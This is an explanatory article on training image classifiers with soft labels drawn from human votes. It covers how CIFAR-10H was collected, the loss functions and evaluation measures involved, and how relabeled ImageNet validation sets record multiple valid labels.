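# Training image classifiers on human label distributions: CIFAR-10H and related datasets

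## What does it mean to train a classifier on a distribution of human labels?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of pictures, each labeled with one class. People supply the labels, and they sometimes disagree about the same picture. The usual practice is to keep only the majority label (the class that most annotators chose) and discard the other votes before training.

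Training a classifier on a distribution of human labels means using the share of annotators who chose each class as the target for an image, rather than a single label. If 30 of 51 annotators call a picture a cat, 15 call it a dog and 6 call it a deer, the network's target is 30/51 cat, 15/51 dog and 6/51 deer. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of about 51 human judgments for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Much of the later work builds on CIFAR-10H.

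A one-hot label, or hard label, puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Soft labels can come from human votes, a formula or another network.

### From a picture to a loss

A classifier network outputs one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then dividing each value by their sum, which makes the total 1.

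Suppose model A's logits for a picture are 2.0 for cat, 1.3 for dog and 0.2 for deer, and those for the other seven classes are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which sum to 12.28. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For the same picture, model B predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and the standard choice is cross-entropy. With a one-hot label, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeled class. If the label is "cat", model A's loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51, and model B's is much lower, at −log 0.98, or 0.02. The loss doesn't depend on how either model divided the remaining probability between dog and deer.

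With a distribution as the target, the loss runs over all the classes. Write p(c) for the share of annotators who chose class c, and q(c) for the network's probability. Then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where the sum covers every class. This is the soft cross-entropy. The vote shares are 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118, so model A's loss is 0.588 × 0.51 + 0.294 × 1.20 + 0.118 × 2.30, which comes to about 0.93. Model B's loss is about 1.91, and the order has reversed. Nearly all of model B's loss comes from the 21 people who saw a dog or a deer, classes to which it gave one percent each.

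The effect on learning is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves each logit. For cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient is the prediction minus the target, q − p (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026, *Same Target, Different Basins*). Under the one-hot label "cat", model A's gradient is −0.40 for cat, +0.30 for dog and +0.10 for deer. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. It keeps doing this because the cat probability never quite reaches 1 under softmax. Under the human distribution, model A's gradient is close to zero because its prediction already almost matches the votes. Model B's gradient for cat is +0.39, so training lowers its confidence.

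### The lowest possible loss

A perfect one-hot prediction has a loss of zero. A perfect prediction of a split vote does not. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give the identity that explains why:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), is the entropy of the human distribution. It depends only on the annotators, so training doesn't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss on a picture is therefore its label entropy, and a network reaches it only by reproducing the vote shares exactly. For the 30–15–6 picture the entropy is about 0.92, so Model A's loss of 0.93 is close to the minimum.

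When all 51 people agree on a picture, the human distribution is a one-hot label with zero entropy, so training on distributions changes the target only for pictures on which the annotators disagree. A raw loss measured against distributions isn't comparable to one measured against one-hot labels, because the first includes the entropy of the human distributions as a constant.

### Why the votes might be the better target

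None of this arithmetic settles which model is better. Each wins under its own target. Peterson and colleagues offered an argument for the distribution, and it starts from what training is for. A network minimizes its loss on pictures whose labels are at hand, but the people who train it want a low loss on pictures it has never met. The label of a new picture x is unknown, so the thing to minimize is an average over the labels it might have, each weighted by its probability p(y|x), "the probability of label y given image x":

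expected loss on x = Σ p(y = c | x) × loss(prediction for x, label c)

Training on majority labels in effect replaces p(y|x) with a distribution that puts 1 on the winning class and 0 on every other class. Peterson and colleagues pointed out that this estimate is optimal only if p(y|x) is zero for all the other classes. For the picture above, that would mean 21 of 51 people had picked a class with no chance of being right. Because p(y|x) can't be observed directly, Peterson and colleagues proposed using the human vote shares as a closer estimate. With those shares in the formula and −log q(c) as the loss, the expected loss becomes the soft cross-entropy. They predicted that a closer estimate of p(y|x) would improve generalization and robustness.

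The argument from probabilities gives a more direct reason to expect more sensible confidence than to expect higher accuracy. A classifier that only has to name one class does best by naming the most probable one, and the majority label identifies that class whether its share is 59% or 100%. If the true classes of pictures like this one followed the votes, "cat" would be the best guess and would still be wrong 41% of the time, whichever target the network had learned from. Higher accuracy needs something more, for instance that learning how dog-like a certain cat looks helps the network with other cats and dogs. Peterson and colleagues made a similar suggestion, writing that human confusions carry similarity structure and that a network which mistakes a dog for a cat might generalize better than one which mistakes it for a truck.

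The distortion comes from taking the majority vote, not from using one-hot labels. Suppose the network gets a single label at each step, drawn at random from the 51 votes. The gradient then varies from step to step, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that its average is q − p, the same as with the full distribution. If one person labels each picture, about 59% of pictures like this one will be labeled "cat", and a network that cannot memorize them all will learn a confidence near 59%. If 51 people vote on each picture and only the most common label is kept, nearly every such picture will be labeled "cat", and the network will learn to be almost certain. This fits a theoretical prediction in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) that the confidence of a classifier fitted to majority votes becomes less trustworthy as the number of labelers grows.

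### The assumption that carries the argument

Everything above holds only if the human distribution reflects the true uncertainty about an image better than the majority label does, a condition that Peterson and colleagues stated themselves. People disagree for many reasons, only some of which have to do with the image. *Deep learning from the crowd* (2026), a study of volunteers' galaxy classifications, lists annotator errors, problems with the interface, imprecise labeling schemes, ambiguity, and difficulty, such as low resolution. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) adds differences in cultural or background knowledge.

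Careless clicks are the most obvious problem. Suppose that 5% of all answers are random choices among the ten classes. A clear photograph of a truck then gets about 4.5% of its votes on wrong classes, and the loss trains the network to assign those classes the same share of probability, although the image is not ambiguous. Because the loss uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, one careless click can also increase it substantially. If one person in 51 clicks "frog" by accident and the network gives frog a probability of 0.0001, that click adds 0.18 to the loss, nine times model B's whole loss against the label "cat".

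Errors that people share are harder to deal with than random ones, because adding annotators reduces only the random variation in vote shares. If most people mistake the young horse in an image for a deer, a thousand annotators will only give a more precise estimate of how common that mistake is. The majority label would also be wrong, so shared errors are not a reason to return to it.

A blurred photograph of a cat has one true class, however unclear the image is. CIFAR-10H itself provides evidence about such images. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) used its votes to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. They merged the ten classes into two groups, took the smaller of the two vote shares for each image, and averaged those shares across images. They did this for four different groupings,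 and in all four a Vision Transformer (a type of network that was then recent) had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum.

That cannot happen if the votes measure the uncertainty about CIFAR-10's own labels. Ishida and colleagues found signs that the network might have overfitted to the test images to some degree, but its error stayed below the estimate even on a newly collected test set. Their explanation is that the original labels carry information from before the pictures were shrunk. CIFAR-10's creators searched the web by class name, shrank the pictures they found, and then had people remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and had to name them from scratch. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the human votes instead, the network's error rose to about the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

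*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) therefore treats the CIFAR-10H distributions as "corrupted" soft labels that overstate the uncertainty about the original class. In the two-class version, which separates animals from vehicles, the transformer misclassifies 0.05% of the images. It also worked from the shrunken images, so they contain more information than the annotators extracted, at least for this coarse distinction. This weakens the assumption, but it does not show that the votes are a worse estimate than the majority label, which errs in the opposite direction by leaving out uncertainty altogether.

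*Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes two CIFAR-10H images that show the effect of replacing the label distribution with the majority label. In one, an ambiguous cat, most annotators chose the right label, so the majority label loses only their uncertainty. The other was originally labeled "deer", but annotators disagreed about it and their labels did not recover that class. A majority label for that image would put full probability on a wrong class, while the distribution would still reflect the disagreement.

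Whether the human distribution is the right training target depends on what y stands for. If the aim is to predict what people will see in a picture, the distribution is the right target by definition, apart from sampling error. If the aim is to predict what was actually photographed, the distribution is a proxy, and how good a proxy it is has to be tested. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution "is the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". Their claim depends on the disagreement being legitimate. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) instead treats each vote as a noisy copy of one true label. In its simulations on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise, majority voting over many labelers cuts the noise sharply when the noise rate is low, as one should expect when every image has a single true label by construction. Real photographs include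 both images with one true label and images on which annotators legitimately disagree, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which kind a given image is.

New votes can also show that an image's original label was wrong. Pavlovic and colleagues call the resulting change in the image's most common label a mode shift. Mode shifts complicate any comparison between the new distributions and the old labels, because a network trained on the distributions learns from corrected labels as well as from the annotators' uncertainty.

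### How to measure the result

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable class matches the label. Nothing else about the prediction affects it, so models A and B score the same on the cat picture.

Soft cross-entropy, which some papers call soft NLL (for negative log-likelihood), serves as a test score as well as a training loss. For testing, researchers average H(p, q) over images that the network did not train on. Subtracting the label entropy gives the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is zero when the prediction matches the votes exactly. It weights each class by its share of the human votes, so it heavily penalizes a network that gives little probability to a class people chose. The reverse version, KL(q ‖ p), is also zero only when q equals p. Singh and colleagues mistakenly claim that it would be lowest for a prediction that puts everything on the top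 class, but it favors a single peak only when the network cannot match the whole distribution.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted and target probabilities. It uses no logarithm, so a single class to which the model gives too little probability cannot dominate the score. The two models from the worked example compare as follows.

| Measure (lower is better) | Model A: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Model B: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
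|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against "cat" | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Soft cross-entropy against the votes | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence from the votes | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Brier score against "cat" | 0.26 | 0.0006 |
| Brier score against the votes | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

Which classifier scores better depends on whether predictions are compared with the one-hot label or the human votes, not on whether the measure is cross-entropy or Brier score. The reference is therefore the first thing to check in any reported result. Training on distributions can also improve the fit to the votes without improving accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, chosen to cover the range of disagreement. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with distributions, a difference well within chance, while the KL divergence fell from 0.60 with majority labels to 0.41 with distributions.

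Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80 has a gap of 0.10.

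Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated, and so have a low ECE, if it ignores the image and always reports the base rate. On CIFAR-10's test set, which has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, this classifier would assign every class a probability of 10% for every image. Pavlovic and colleagues object that ECE measures calibration only for the top class, not for the rest of the distribution. Researchers also disagree about whether a prediction should be judged correct against the original label or the human votes.

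The two remaining terms describe test conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is tested on. For example, Peterson and colleagues tested their networks on recognizing photographs of ibexes and gazelles as "deer". An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier fail, usually by changing pixel values in the direction that increases the loss. Peterson and colleagues expected human labels to help most when an attack pushes an image toward a class it already resembles.

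## How were the CIFAR-10H labels collected, and what do they contain?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10H covers only the test images. Peterson and colleagues collected the judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. From the start, the data were used both to train classifiers and to test psychological theories of how people categorize things. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports the psychological work and describes the procedure more fully.

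### The task

Workers saw one image at a time, enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, with the ten class names in a circle around it. They were asked to click the right name as quickly and accurately as possible, but had no time limit. The order of the names varied between workers, so those who tended to click in the same spot would not all add votes to the same class.

Workers first practiced on three blocks of 20 images from the CIFAR-10 training set. Anyone who got less than 75% of a block right had to repeat it, so the votes come from people who had shown they could mostly reproduce CIFAR-10's labels. Each worker then classified 200 test images, 20 from each class, with an attention check after every 20 images. Each check used an image chosen because its class was unmistakable. Battleday and colleagues removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The session took 15 minutes on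 average and paid $1.50, or $6 an hour. Workers therefore spent at most 4.5 seconds on each test image, on average.

Peterson and colleagues give the number of workers as 2,571, and the 2020 article gives 2,570. Only 2,571 fits the total of 511,400 judgments that both papers report, because 2,571 minus 14 leaves 2,557 people, who judged 200 images each. Each image received between 47 and 63 judgments, with an average of 51.

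### Why the images are so small

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. On sharp photographs of clearly distinct things, people make so few errors that a modest number of responses would carry hardly any signal. CIFAR-10 also contains images close to the border between two classes, whereas the curators of some other datasets picked each image as a good example of its class. The choice was also practical, because ten thousand images were few enough for about 50 judgments each and researchers were still developing leading classifiers on CIFAR-10.

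The images' low resolution affects what the votes mean. Battleday and colleagues note that low resolution creates ambiguity by removing information, which differs from the ambiguity of two things that look alike even when clear. Someone who can't tell whether a gray smudge is a bird or an airplane might have no doubt when shown the original photograph. CIFAR-10H alone cannot show how much of the disagreement would remain at a higher resolution.

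### What the release contains

TensorFlow provides a copy of the dataset with one record per test image. Each record contains the image, its original CIFAR-10 label, every individual human label, and the soft label that averages them. Each human label comes with an annotator number, a reaction time and a trial index. The 50,000 training images have only their original labels.

The dataset is more useful than a table of percentages because it includes individual votes, so a researcher can drop the fastest answers, compare annotators, or simulate a smaller panel. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a study of methods for combining annotators' labels, includes a test that simulates a smaller panel using a random subset of the votes, with one to five labels per image. The dataset doesn't include how sure annotators were, because each annotator clicked only once per image.

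### How much people disagree

Annotators chose the original CIFAR-10 label about 95% of the time. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports that an author of CIFAR-10 checked each original label and could correct it, so those labels also depended on human judgment.

Battleday and colleagues reported that annotators agreed unanimously on only around 34% of the images. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, counted 3,565 unanimous images out of 10,000, or 35.7%. Battleday and colleagues also sorted the images into three bands by label entropy. About 8,800 fell into the lowest band (0 to 0.64), about 1,000 into the middle one (0.64 to 1) and about 200 into the highest (1 to 1.37).

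Entropy is hard to picture, so the table translates it into votes. The splits are constructed examples for an image with 51 annotators.

| Votes per class | Label entropy | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | Low |
| 50, 1 | 0.10 | Low |
| 48, 3 | 0.22 | Low |
| 34, 17 | 0.64 | Top of the low band |
| 26, 25 | 0.69 | Middle |
| 30, 15, 6 | 0.92 | Middle |
| 17, 17, 17 | 1.10 | High |

So an image can fall in the low band even if a third of its annotators disagree with the majority, and it can reach the high band only if at least three classes receive votes. The article describes adding one vote to every class before computing the entropy. That would raise even a unanimous image's entropy to 0.74, so the published boundaries seem to refer to something closer to the raw votes. Among the images Battleday and colleagues chose as examples, annotators clearly agreed on an airplane and a cat but were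 far less certain about a boat and a bird.

Two figures in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) do not fit these counts as stated. The first, attributed to the Battleday article, is that only around 30% of images had high disagreement. The entropy bands suggest a smaller share, since the middle and high bands together hold about 12% of the images. The 30% figure could only hold with a lower threshold for "high". The second is that about 77.2% of images have votes on "only two labels". This must mean at most two, because 35.7% of images are unanimous and the two shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%. On that reading, about 36% of images have votes in one class, 42% in exactly two, and 23% in three or more.

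CIFAR-10H contains little disagreement compared with other datasets. Singh and Pakrashi rescaled label entropy to run from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.075 for CIFAR-10H, compared with 0.247 for FER+, a set of face photographs in which up to ten people per image named the emotion. *CROWDLAB* calls the agreement in CIFAR-10H unrealistically high for testing methods that combine labels, and uses a harder subset as its main benchmark. On most images, the human distribution is therefore nearly the same training target as the majority label. Any benefit from training on the distribution has to come from the roughly one image in eight with a strongly split vote, or from many very small differences on the rest.

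### When the majority disagrees with the original label

For a few images, the most common human answer differs from the original label. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images per class, but when *Human-in-the-loop* assigns each image to its majority class, the class sizes range from 981 to 1,015. At least 19 images must therefore have left the smallest class. The true number could be higher, because the totals stay the same when one image moves from deer to horse and another moves from horse to deer.

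The 95% agreement rate implies that at most about 1,000 of the 10,000 labels would change if each image were given the class with the most votes. A label changes only if another class wins, which requires at least half of the image's votes to disagree with the original label. Only about 5% of all votes disagree, enough to make up half the votes on about 1,000 images. The upper and lower limits are far apart, but the release contains both the original label and the new votes for every image, so a user can count the changes directly.

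Battleday and colleagues report that agreement with the original label was as low as 0% for an individual image, although their earlier preprint gives a minimum of 9%. When nobody chose the original label, it may have been wrong, or the shrunken image may have misled everyone, and the votes are not enough to tell which.

### Why a vote splits

If accidental clicks on the wrong name are independent and equally common on all images, they can explain at most about 2 in every 100 votes. At a 2% slip rate, the chance that all 51 annotators of an image avoid a slip is 0.98 to the power of 51, or 36%, which is almost exactly the share of unanimous images. A higher rate would leave fewer unanimous images than the dataset contains. About 5 in 100 votes differ from the original label, so most of the disagreement has some other cause.

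The same calculation suggests that not every split vote is a sign of ambiguity. If all 10,000 images were clear and annotators made mistakes 2% of the time, with the mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 75% of images would have votes in at most two classes, close to the actual 77.2%. Singh and Pakrashi report that 50.4% of the images "receive multiple valid classifications from humans" while eight neural networks all agree on one class. But they count an image as divided if even one annotator dissents, and many of those lone votes may be mistakes. Mistakes at this rate could not plausibly explain a much larger split, such as 34 to 17.

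The pattern of confusions is also evidence against random clicking. People most often confuse cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. A separate relabeling project, CIFAR-10N, found preferences within such pairs that accidental clicks would not produce. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that its 747 workers favored "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer", although the original labels are evenly balanced.

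Those pairs probably combine two different problems. No animal is both a cat and a dog, so a split between them reflects what the annotators could make out in the image. A pickup might reasonably count as an automobile or a truck even in a perfect photograph, so that split reflects how people understand the names. Higher-resolution images would mainly help with the first problem, but you can't tell from the votes alone which problem caused a split.

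Annotators' agreement with the original labels ranged from 71% to 100%. Those below 75% stayed in the data because the 75% cutoff applied only to the attention checks. Some may have been careless with the harder images, and others may have found small pictures difficult or defined the classes differently. The release identifies annotators by number, so researchers can look for people who consistently answer differently from the rest.

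The votes cannot separate doubt within a person from disagreement between people. Collins and colleagues give the example of an image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to be one class and 49% likely to be another. Everyone clicks the first class, so the vote is unanimous even though each annotator was almost evenly split. A vote of 26 to 25 could also come from 51 people who were all guessing or from two groups who were each quite sure. Collins and colleagues therefore collected a further dataset, CIFAR-10S, by asking annotators for probabilities.

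### Can a model predict how people split?

If disagreement comes largely from the images, a good description of an image should predict how people will vote on it. Battleday and colleagues tested this with two long-standing psychological theories. In prototype theory, people compare a new object with an average member of each category, while in exemplar theory they compare it with all the members they remember. Exemplar models have usually fitted people's choices better in laboratory experiments with simple artificial shapes.

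Both models treat an image as a point in a space of features, and both assume that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. The prototype model measures the distance from the image to the average of a class. The exemplar model adds up the image's similarities to all 1,000 members of the class. A choice rule then turns the similarities into predicted vote shares:

p(class i) = S(i)^γ / Σ S(j)^γ

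Here S(i) is the image's similarity to class i, the sum covers all ten classes, and γ controls how strongly the predicted choices favor the most similar classes. If an image lies at distance 1.0 from the cat prototype, 1.5 from the dog prototype, and far from the other eight, the predicted shares are 62% cat and 38% dog at γ = 1, and 82% and 18% at γ = 3. At γ = 0, every class gets the same share.

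The features came from five sources: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges (histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG), a network trained without labels, and two classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10's one-hot labels. Battleday and colleagues left the networks unchanged and used the human votes to fit only the psychological models. In the simplest prototype model, all features count equally. The "linear" version has one learned weight per feature, and the "quadratic" version has a separate set of learned weights for each class.

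The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of theory. Models predicted the votes well with AlexNet or DenseNet features and poorly with the other three kinds. With DenseNet features, the quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model also beat DenseNet's own output probabilities, mostly on images with medium or high entropy. The best prototype model scored 3% higher than the network and 2% higher than the exemplar model at predicting the second most common human answer.

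That prototype model does better partly because it is more flexible. With the 456 DenseNet features listed in the preprint, a quadratic model fits more than 4,500 weights, about ten times as many as an exemplar model with one weight per feature. A standard penalty for extra parameters changed the overall results little. The final scores cover all 10,000 images and use parameters averaged over five rounds of cross-validation, so every image helped fit the model that was scored on it. With half a million votes this probably made little difference, but the scores are not a pure test on unseen images.

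The team's claim about prototype and exemplar models changed over time. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) used over 300,000 human judgments and found that both kinds of model came close to the reliability of those judgments. The preprint on CIFAR-10H, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), reported that a prototype model fitted best with every set of features. The 2020 article says only that prototype models perform comparably to exemplar models.

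The weaker claim is safer because AlexNet and DenseNet learn features that let them separate the classes with simple boundaries, which suits prototype models. The article acknowledges this, but notes that prototype and exemplar models also performed about equally well on raw pixels and edge features, which were not designed to make the classes easy to separate. Simulations with artificial categories suggest another reason for the similar performance. When the categories were complex and had few features, exemplar models did increasingly better than prototype models as the number of training examples grew, but this advantage disappeared when there were many features.

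The features that neural networks extract from the images predict these votes. Random slips could not be predicted this way, so a substantial part of the disagreement must depend on the image. But the networks were trained only on one-hot labels, which means they already contained much of the information about which images look like which other classes, even though their output probabilities expressed it imperfectly. Training on human distributions may therefore add less information about similarity than a comparison of the two kinds of label would suggest.

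### The labels are all on the test set

CIFAR-10H relabels CIFAR-10's test images, so researchers who train on it need other images for testing. One solution is to test on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Peterson and colleagues did this, and also trained each network on 9,000 of the relabeled images and held out the other 1,000, repeating this ten times so that every image was held out once. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) uses the first 9,500 test images for training and the original training images for testing.

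After the swap, a network trains on less than a fifth of the usual data, so its accuracy isn't comparable with published CIFAR-10 results. The 50,000 images have no vote distributions in CIFAR-10H, so testing on them can show whether a network predicts the original class but not whether its probabilities match human votes. Checking that match requires the held-out images, and a set of 1,000 contains only about 120 with a strongly split vote.

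Peterson and colleagues also tried training a network on the 50,000 images first and then continuing on CIFAR-10H. This gives a much stronger network, but because the 50,000 images were used in training, a fair test can use only the held-out part of CIFAR-10H and images from other collections.

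## What do relabeled ImageNet test sets record, and can a classifier be trained on them?

ImageNet would be a natural place to repeat the CIFAR-10H experiment, because its photographs are much sharper and it has 1,000 classes instead of ten. The usual version, ImageNet-1k, contains over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers test classifiers on the validation set. Since 2020, several teams have relabeled some or all of those 50,000 validation images. Nearly all the teams recorded which classes appear in an image rather than how people's answers divide among the classes.

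### How each image got a single label

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for each class by name. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that this step determined each picture's label, which was the class in the search query. Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the label without being asked what the picture showed. They saw a grid of pictures with a definition of the class, and were told to tick the pictures that contained it and ignore other objects. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it.

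This procedure hides other valid labels. Someone asked whether a photograph of a desk contains a "monitor" says yes, and is not asked about the keyboard in front of it. The workers also didn't know what the other classes were, so they couldn't tell when one of them fitted better. For example, a worker who didn't know that "school bus" was a class could accept a school bus as a "passenger car". Non-experts also can't be expected to know ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier, so they would probably accept a picture that the search engine returned for the wrong breed.

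Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 ImageNet validation images in the training set, each with a different label from its validation counterpart. They could check the labels of 331 training copies against a list of valid labels, and 219 (66%) were on it.

### Two correct labels are not a fifty-fifty chance

One ImageNet photograph of a desk has the official label "monitor". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives it seven labels, all correct at the same time: monitor, mouse, desk, desktop computer, lamp, studio couch and computer keyboard.

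For the desk photograph, the label set {mouse, keyboard} means that both objects are in the picture, whereas a distribution with 50% on each means that there is one object and it could be either. If you ask people whether the desk photograph contains a mouse, nearly everyone will say yes. If you ask whether a blurred animal is a cat, and half of them see a dog, about half will say yes.

The two cases need different outputs from a network. Softmax makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1, which suits the blurred animal because the animal belongs to only one class. On the desk photograph, softmax can't give both objects a probability near 1. With a target of 0.5 for each object, the best the network can do is predict 0.5 for each, which leaves the loss at 0.69. The same output would also represent uncertainty about which of the two objects was present.

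For a label set, the usual choice is a separate yes/no output for every class. The sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns each logit z into a probability without reference to the other logits. The loss adds up one small cross-entropy per class:

loss = −Σ [t(c) log s(c) + (1 − t(c)) log(1 − s(c))]

Here t(c) is 1 if class c is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the logits for mouse and keyboard are both 3 and all the others are very low. Softmax gives each of the two classes 0.5, while sigmoid gives each 0.95. With sigmoid, the two objects together add only 0.10 to the loss, and further training can push that toward zero.

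For the blurred animal, though, sigmoid targets of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog are correct for each class separately, but they don't rule out the animal being both or neither.

A single picture can also contain several objects, one of which is hard to classify. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of a soccer ball next to a terrier, where one annotator calls the dog a Scotch terrier and another calls it a toy terrier. If six in ten people said Scotch terrier and the rest said toy terrier, the natural targets would be 1 for the ball, which is certainly there, 0.6 for Scotch terrier and 0.4 for toy terrier. These add up to 2, so they need separate outputs. A label set that listed all three classes would not record that only one of the two breeds can be right.

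### What each team recorded

Tsipras and colleagues came closest to a human distribution. They took ten validation images from each class, 10,000 in total, and collected about 14 possible labels per image from the official label and the predictions of ten networks. New workers then answered ImageNet's original question for each of those labels. Nine workers saw each grid of 48 images and ticked the ones that contained the class. The share who ticked an image is its selection frequency for that class. Workers chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often for more than 70%.

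Selection frequencies are graded, like vote shares, but each comes from a separate yes-or-no question, so they needn't add up to 1. Suppose all nine workers tick an image for "mouse", eight for "keyboard" and seven for "desk". The frequencies are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.78, which total 2.67. Dividing each by the total would give the mouse 37.5%, and a softmax network trained on the results would learn to assign a low probability to an object that every worker saw. A network with sigmoid outputs could use the frequencies as they are, with each output predicting the share of people who would say yes to that label.

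Even then, the frequencies depend partly on how the question is asked. Asking whether a picture contains a given class encourages people to say yes, and workers often accepted as many as ten classes for a picture with one object in it. They accepted far fewer when they saw the candidate labels side by side. Tsipras and colleagues used this side-by-side format for the 6,761 images on which another label seemed plausible. For each image, nine workers chose a label for every object and named the main one. Of the 10,000 images in the study, 2,156 contained objects from several classes, and for 650 of those, most workers named a main object that didn't match the official label.

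The main-object votes do add up to 100%, because each worker names one object. But workers can disagree about which object stands out or about what that object is, and the votes don't separate the two. A five-to-four split between "mouse" and "keyboard" probably reflects disagreement about which object stands out, while the same split between two terrier breeds reflects disagreement about the dog's breed.

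Beyer and colleagues relabeled the whole validation set as ReaL ("reassessed labels"). Six networks proposed labels for each image. If all six agreed with the official label, it was kept without human review, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five raters judged each of these images, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight proposed labels at a time, where "yes" meant they were 95% sure. A statistical model estimated each rater's reliability and combined the five answers to decide whether to keep each label. For animals, the official label counted as a sixth answer, because telling species and breeds apart takes expertise. ReaL has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163.

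Merging the raters' answers removes most of what a distribution would record. In ReaL, a label that all five raters accepted looks the same as one that only just passed. But Beyer and colleagues also released the individual answers, so researchers could build a graded version for about half of the validation set.

In *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues had three experts review every distinct prediction that 70 networks made on 20,000 validation images, according to Vasudevan and colleagues. About 20% of the images had more than one valid label.

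Vasudevan and colleagues used those labels to review the 676 apparent mistakes that a leading 2022 network made on the 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewed them all, sometimes using image searches, and found that 298 (44%) were correct or unclear, or had a problematic original label. In one case, the network predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough". The panel also found that 92 of a second network's 198 new predictions were correct or had a problematic label. A label set built from the proposals of existing networks is therefore likely to be missing correct labels that a later network will predict.

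In *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes rather than complete label sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious images, and Mechanical Turk workers reviewed them. Vasudevan and colleagues give the resulting error rate as 5.83%.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough relabeling so far. Seven trained annotators worked through the validation set in groups of related classes, wrote a working definition of each class from its images, and drew a box around each object they labeled. They could consult several models' predictions. Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images have more than one label, and 3.8% contain no ImageNet class. A second pass to catch remaining errors is under way, and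 they expect it to make only minor changes.

### Why the error rates differ

Volkov and colleagues sorted the images in each earlier relabeling into the categories they used for their own. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, as shares of the images each team covered.

| Label set | Images | More than one label | Official label not among the new ones | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
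| Tsipras, 2020 | 10,000 | 21.6% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| ReaL, 2020 | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Shankar, 2020 | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Northcutt, 2021 | 5,440 | 11.0% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| ReImageNet, 2026 | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

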